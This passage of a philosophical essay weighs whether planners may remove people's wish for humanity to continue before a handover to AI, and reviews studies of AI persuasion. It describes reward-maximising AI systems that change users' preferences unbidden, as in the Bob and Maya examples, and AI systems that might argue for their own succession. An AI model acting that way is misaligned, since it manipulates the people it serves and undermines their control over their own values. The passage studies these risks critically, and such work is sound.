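She can answer that we owe people some things that are not for their benefit. Suppose an accountant forges a client's signature on a pension contract that the client was foolishly refusing to sign. He has made her richer but still wronged her, because the decision was hers. A clerk who spots the forgery has a reason to stop it because the client has authority over her own affairs, not because he is concerned for his own record. If people have similar authority over their values, the planners have a reason not to drug them and everyone else has a reason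 to stop the planners.

St. Jules objects to limits that don't derive from people's welfare or attitudes, because he thinks that setting them means imposing too much on people instead of listening to them. The objection has less force against a limit based on a person's authority, because she can waive it. If the client asks her accountant to sign for her, the clerk has no reason to interfere.

This answer has the uncomfortable consequence that a bystander who switches off the planners' machine brings about A, which he considers 500 worse than C. But the clerk also leaves the client poorer than the forgery would have, and he still seems right to stop it.

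The bystander should say that he has a reason to protect ninety-nine people from manipulation, but only by means that respect everyone's authority. If he aimed instead to have as few people manipulated as possible, he ought to manipulate one person whenever that would protect ninety-nine others. He would then be treating authority as something to maximise, so it would belong in the ranking of outcomes, where antifrustrationism has no place for it.

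### Trust and error

St. Jules also thinks there are good indirect reasons not to change people without their consent. Doing so tends to make things worse for them, and it damages trust and cooperation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who probably know less. Antifrustrationists can accept all this without adding anything to their view, because mistakes and distrust frustrate people's wishes.

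There is a serious risk that planners will mistake people who have only stopped thinking about humanity's future, and who still have the wish, for people who have lost it. If p is the probability that the drug has only stopped the hundred people from thinking about that future, C's expected score is −1,000p, which is better than A's −500 only if p is below one half.

Removing the wish also removes a safeguard, because people who had stopped caring whether humanity continues might not check whether the AI systems have terrible unmet wishes of their own. People who still wanted humanity to continue would have a motive to check, and to call off the handover in time if they found such wishes.

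Loss of trust is a weaker objection in this case. Distrust harms people's later dealings with one another, and after a handover those dealings end with the final generation. If the drug worked on everyone and nobody found out, no trust would be lost. Indirect objections like this one therefore count most against clumsy planners, but secretly drugging people seems no less wrong when the planners are good at it.

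### Why honest argument is harder than it looks

Open argument seems to avoid these problems. The planners could tell people that a handover is coming, that it will frustrate their wish for humanity to continue, and that they would be better off without the wish. But someone could believe all of this and still have no reason to think that humanity's continuation isn't worth wanting. As Enoch says of the fox, the fact that he can't reach the grapes is "no evidence that they are sour".

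Philosophers call this the difference between the right and wrong kinds of reasons for an attitude. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but the money isn't evidence that it's true. The right kind of reason to believe something is evidence that it is true, and the right kind of reason to want something is that it is good in some way. Enoch explains the difference using Derek Parfit's terms, in which object-given reasons are about the thing believed or wanted, while state-given reasons are about the effects of believing or wanting it.

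*The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* argues that the two distinctions don't match exactly, because the scheme can't account for the right kind of reasons against believing or intending something. Enoch acknowledges the dispute but thinks his diagnosis holds for many standard cases. The planners' argument looks like one of them, since it is about the disadvantages of having the wish.

People usually can't drop a wish because losing it would be beneficial, just as an insomniac can't fall asleep by thinking about how much good it would do him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* reports that some philosophers think such incentives are reasons only to try to desire something, not to desire it. Likewise, if the planners convinced a woman, she would have a reason to try to lose her wish, but she would probably still need a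 pill or a hypnotist. Even after arguing honestly, the planners would then end up asking her to consent to another method.

Someone might sensibly agree to lose her wish for humanity to continue if nobody can prevent the handover to AI and worrying about it keeps her awake. Enoch thinks that a preference needn't be any less autonomous because someone formed it for the benefits of having it. But the planners can't honestly call the handover unavoidable while they are still deciding whether to go ahead with it. If they tell her that keeping the wish will leave her worse off, and they are the ones who will make her worse off, they are pressuring her.

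They could instead give her reasons of the right kind, which must be about humanity's future itself. One such reason is that later generations will have unmet wishes. She is unlikely to find this decisive unless she already accepts something like antifrustrationism, because otherwise those generations' fulfilled wishes could make up for the unmet ones.

The planners might do better with wishes that depend on other wishes. If a man wants humanity to continue only so somebody will protect whales, they could show him that whales would be better off without people. A woman who wants humanity to continue for its own sake is harder to argue with, especially for an antifrustrationist, who doesn't believe anything is worth wanting apart from people's preferences. Enoch concedes that his diagnosis needs revising if preferences determine what is desirable, but he thinks it still holds for preferences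 that depend on other preferences.

### Agreeing for oneself and agreeing for everyone

Consent can make it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong her. Enoch thinks people have this power because they need it to live autonomous lives. But coercion undermines consent, which is why handing your wallet to an armed robber doesn't make it his, and many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines it too. So if the planners frighten people with gloomy broadcasts and then offer them a pill, they can't rely on people's agreement to justify giving it to them.

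In better conditions, a woman can agree to lose her wish for humanity to continue. Removing it then doesn't override her authority or go against any wish she has for others to leave her mind alone. But she has agreed only to a change in herself. She may want to lose the wish so she can sleep better, without wanting a handover, and she can't agree to a handover on other people's behalf.

If eighty of the hundred people vote to remove everyone's wish, they still aren't entitled to drug the other twenty, just as a majority isn't entitled to change a minority's religion by vote. A vote on the handover itself is different, because everyone has to live with the same outcome. Majorities settle other shared matters, such as whether to build a dam, even though some people lose.

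Suppose the eighty give up their wish by consent and the twenty keep theirs. The handover then scores −200, which is better than A's −500, so an antifrustrationist has a reason to go ahead if a majority may decide. But voters can later reverse most decisions they regret, and a handover eventually leaves no voters to do so. It also requires the twenty to have no children, and many people would say no majority can demand that. Requiring everyone to agree would protect the twenty, but it would let one person block the handover against everyone else's wishes.

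The order of events matters even when each person consents freely. Imagine sixty people oppose a handover and forty favour it. Before the vote, twenty-five of the sixty take a pill because worry is keeping them awake, and afterwards they don't care enough to vote. The handover passes by forty votes to thirty-five. Nobody has tricked or pressured anyone, and nobody has come to think the handover is a better idea. But the twenty-five have, without meaning to, taken away the majority the other thirty-five were relying on. Holding the vote before anyone took the pill would have prevented this.

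## What does evidence on AI persuasion add?

Planners who wanted to weaken people's wish for humanity to continue could try using AI systems to persuade people individually, since no known pill removes that wish. Researchers have tested such systems against highly skilled human persuaders.

### Chatbots against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

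| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them, and it beat them again after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

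The AI's lead seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

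If an AI system got people to sign a petition for a handover, many of them might still want humanity to continue. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people over 10 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the size of the effect on attitudes didn't predict the size of the effect on behaviour.

### How long the effects last and how accurate the claims are

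In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The team preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

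Results over shorter periods vary. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. In the part of the study with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained after a month.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI system for five minutes, either about how Republicans think or about cats and dogs. The first topic made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect had faded within a week. Most effects in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) didn't last either. But *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a moderate gain in intellectual humility that was just as large two weeks later.

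In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the AI models' factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

Still, people weren't good at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

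### Would it work on the wish for humanity to continue?

A limited search found no experiment that tried to change people's attitudes to human extinction or to succession by AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments people give about whether AI would protect humanity or succeed it, but doesn't test whether anyone can talk them out of their views.

The policy experiments allow only a rough guess. Of the people who initially opposed the position and talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting it. If the same share of the hundred people gave up their wish for humanity to continue, 52 would keep it and a handover would score −520, slightly worse than the −500 for option A, in which humanity continues. But only about a seventh of the average effect remained months later. If the same fraction of these changes lasted, 93 people would have the wish and a handover would score −930. Planners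 would have to carry out the handover soon after the conversations or keep the conversations going, and it isn't known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Even this guess probably overstates what the planners could achieve. Someone's opinion about a tax may depend on facts she hasn't heard, so a persuader who supplies them could change her mind. Facts are less likely to move someone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake.

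The ratings are also a poor measure of whether anyone has lost a preference. A participant who moves from 30 to 43 has changed her answer, but hearing one side for fourteen minutes may not have changed what she would want if she considered the matter fully. If her rating later drifts back, she may have lost a preference and regained it, or she may never have lost it.

The experiments could also understate what AI can do. They measured the effect of conversations about ordinary politics with an unfamiliar AI, whereas people may talk to the same AI assistant every day for years. So removing people's wish by persuasion looks more feasible than it did before these systems existed, though the evidence is far from showing that anyone could do it. Feasibility doesn't affect how antifrustrationists rank the options, but it affects how much the ranking matters in practice.

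### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In these experiments, researchers told the AI systems what to argue for. A system could also change what people want without anyone asking it to, because their new wants may be easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of when this happens.

Developers often train an AI system to choose actions that earn the highest total score, or reward. In the usual mathematical model, one fixed reward function describes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues let that function change as the person changes. At time t, the world is in a state s_t and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ_t, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action a_t can affect both. The reward R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the rating she would give the action and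 its result in cognitive state θ, so the same action can get different ratings in different cognitive states.

In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, in which case he stops being one.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

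Suppose that Bob rates each action according to what he wants at the time. Leaving him alone earns 10 at each step, or 10n over n steps. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or 100n − 200 in total. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns more, 20 to 0. Over three, converting him earns more, 100 to 30, and the gap grows with each further step. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he didn't want it to at first.

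Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two versions of a person and an irreversible change. A system that scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it.

They compare eight objectives that developers might give a system:

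| Whose ratings count | What happens to ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at each step | Converted, given three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converted | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
| Bob's at the start | Left alone | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Those Bob would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve |
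| Bob's at each step, with no influence allowed | Left alone | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait can still pay |
| Those of one version of Bob, picked by the designers | Depends on their pick | Designers must decide which version is right |
| Every version's, with no version worse off than if the system did nothing | Left alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

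Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the first objective, and that the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles the second.

They also show that ratings alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she objects to now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudge and hardly anyone would approve of converting Bob.

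### Two ways to reduce frustration

Antifrustrationists would not count the 100 points that Bob awards once he is a conspiracy theorist. They would score leaving ordinary Bob alone at 0, and converting him at −100 for the first step and 0 afterwards. A system that minimised frustration would therefore leave him alone, however far ahead it planned. This is an advantage over objectives that reward satisfaction, but it depends on Bob having no frustrated wishes to begin with.

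Suppose Maya's neighbour plays the drums every evening, and she wants quiet with strength 3. An AI system told to minimise total frustration could change either what the neighbour does or what Maya wants. Making the neighbour stop would frustrate him with strength 4 each evening, which is worse than doing nothing. Talking Maya out of minding would frustrate her once, with strength 20, because she doesn't want anyone to work on her like that. If the system does nothing, her frustration adds up to 18 over six evenings, which is still the best result, but to 21 over seven, which is worse than changing her mind. So a system that plans a week ahead should persuade Maya, even though nobody has told it to.

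The same reasoning applies to the hundred people. A system that counted only the wishes people had at the end would favour option C, in which somebody removes the wish for humanity to continue and a handover follows. If the system counted only the wishes people had at the start, removing those wishes would achieve nothing and the system would keep humanity going. But it would also have to disregard anyone who later changed their mind for good reasons.

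The last rule in the table also forbids option C if humanity will continue unless the system acts, because people as they are now would rather the system did nothing. However, if a handover will take place unless the system acts, the rule can forbid the system to stop it, even if everyone alive wants it stopped. This is because the system could turn people into supporters of succession, and those possible supporters would object to its stopping the handover.

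### Cultural change without a planner

People's wishes can also change over decades without any planner or AI system intending it. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people form preferences by interacting with tools, media and one another, and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. AI systems are now part of this process, since they recommend videos, write social media posts and answer children's questions.

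There are some signs that culture is becoming more open to AI succeeding humanity. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), ideas in favour of succession have gained momentum in recent years, and an ideology of giving up humanity's power to set its own goals could soon catch on. Some of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that machines can carry on life from Earth and humanity's legacy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a speculative scenario in which more people want humanity to end, some of them so that AI can make a fresh start. None of these works measures how common such wishes are.

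Slow change could still remove the wish from a population without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that every ten years, twenty of the hundred people die and twenty young adults take their place, only five of whom want humanity to continue. The number with the wish falls from 100 to 85, 70, 55 and then 40. After forty years, the living lose only 400 from a handover, less than the 500 in A.

But the eighty who died never gave up the wish. If wishes about what happens after one's death can be frustrated, as they can on the account of preferences used so far, the handover frustrates theirs too. That adds 800, bringing the total to 1,200, which is more than if the handover had taken place at the start. Waiting for people to die therefore doesn't remove their wishes, although an antifrustrationist who counts only the wishes of the living will treat it as if it does.

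It is also hard to say when slow change counts as influence by AI. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences change with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. That comparison makes sense for one video app, but if a woman and her friends have had AI tutors since they were six, there may be no clear answer to what she would otherwise have wanted. Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" can be hard to specify in practice.

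### What agreement shows when the persuader is very good

Planners might point out that people eventually agreed with them. How strongly this supports their argument depends on how often people would have agreed with a bad one. Suppose a human speaker would convince 60% of listeners with a sound argument for a handover and 20% with an unsound one. Listeners are then three times as likely to agree if the argument is sound. If an AI system would convince 75% with a sound argument and 60% with an unsound one, the ratio falls to 1.25, and agreement is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

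The figures are invented, but people's difficulty in spotting false claims makes the worry reasonable. The worry also applies to consent. If a woman talks to such a system and then agrees to lose her wish for humanity to continue, her agreement is weaker evidence that she understood what she was giving up.

A defender of AI persuasion can reply that much of it consists of informing people. Most of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, and in the 2026 experiments some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. Opponents of a handover could use AI as well, and agreement to one would mean more if people had heard equally skilful cases on both sides. But the companies that control the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and equal access for users wouldn't prevent that.

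Another reply is that people often welcome influence. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately teach children to value fairness and that health services try to change smokers' preferences. Tutoring and therapy chatbots would be useless without influence. This is a good reason not to condemn all influence, but later approval isn't enough to make influence acceptable, because Bob also approves of the influence on him once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

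The persuader may also have an interest in the outcome. If a man's nephew advises him to change his will and would inherit the house under the new one, the advice could still be good, but the man should get a second opinion. Likewise, AI systems that argue for a handover might be among the successors, or might work for a company that plans to build the successors. A company could train its systems to present succession favourably even if they had no desire for power.

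An antifrustrationist has a particular reason to care about this, because option C is worse than A if the successors have enough frustrated preferences of their own. Much of the evidence about those preferences would probably have to come from AI systems and their developers, the parties with the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

### What a ban on manipulative AI would cover

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of these practices. The wording the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, during negotiations, would have banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban would have applied if the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, led them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. It would also have covered systems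 that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, again with a condition about harm.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, objected that this wording protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two. They proposed banning the manipulation of preferences as well.

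A person could lose the wish for humanity to continue long before anyone noticed. A woman who stops caring about humanity's future at forty may go on working, voting and seeing her friends as before, and the change may not show until someone asks her at sixty whether she objects to a handover. Even if a regulator traced her answer to an AI system, the people planning the handover could deny that the system had harmed her, since she no longer minds.
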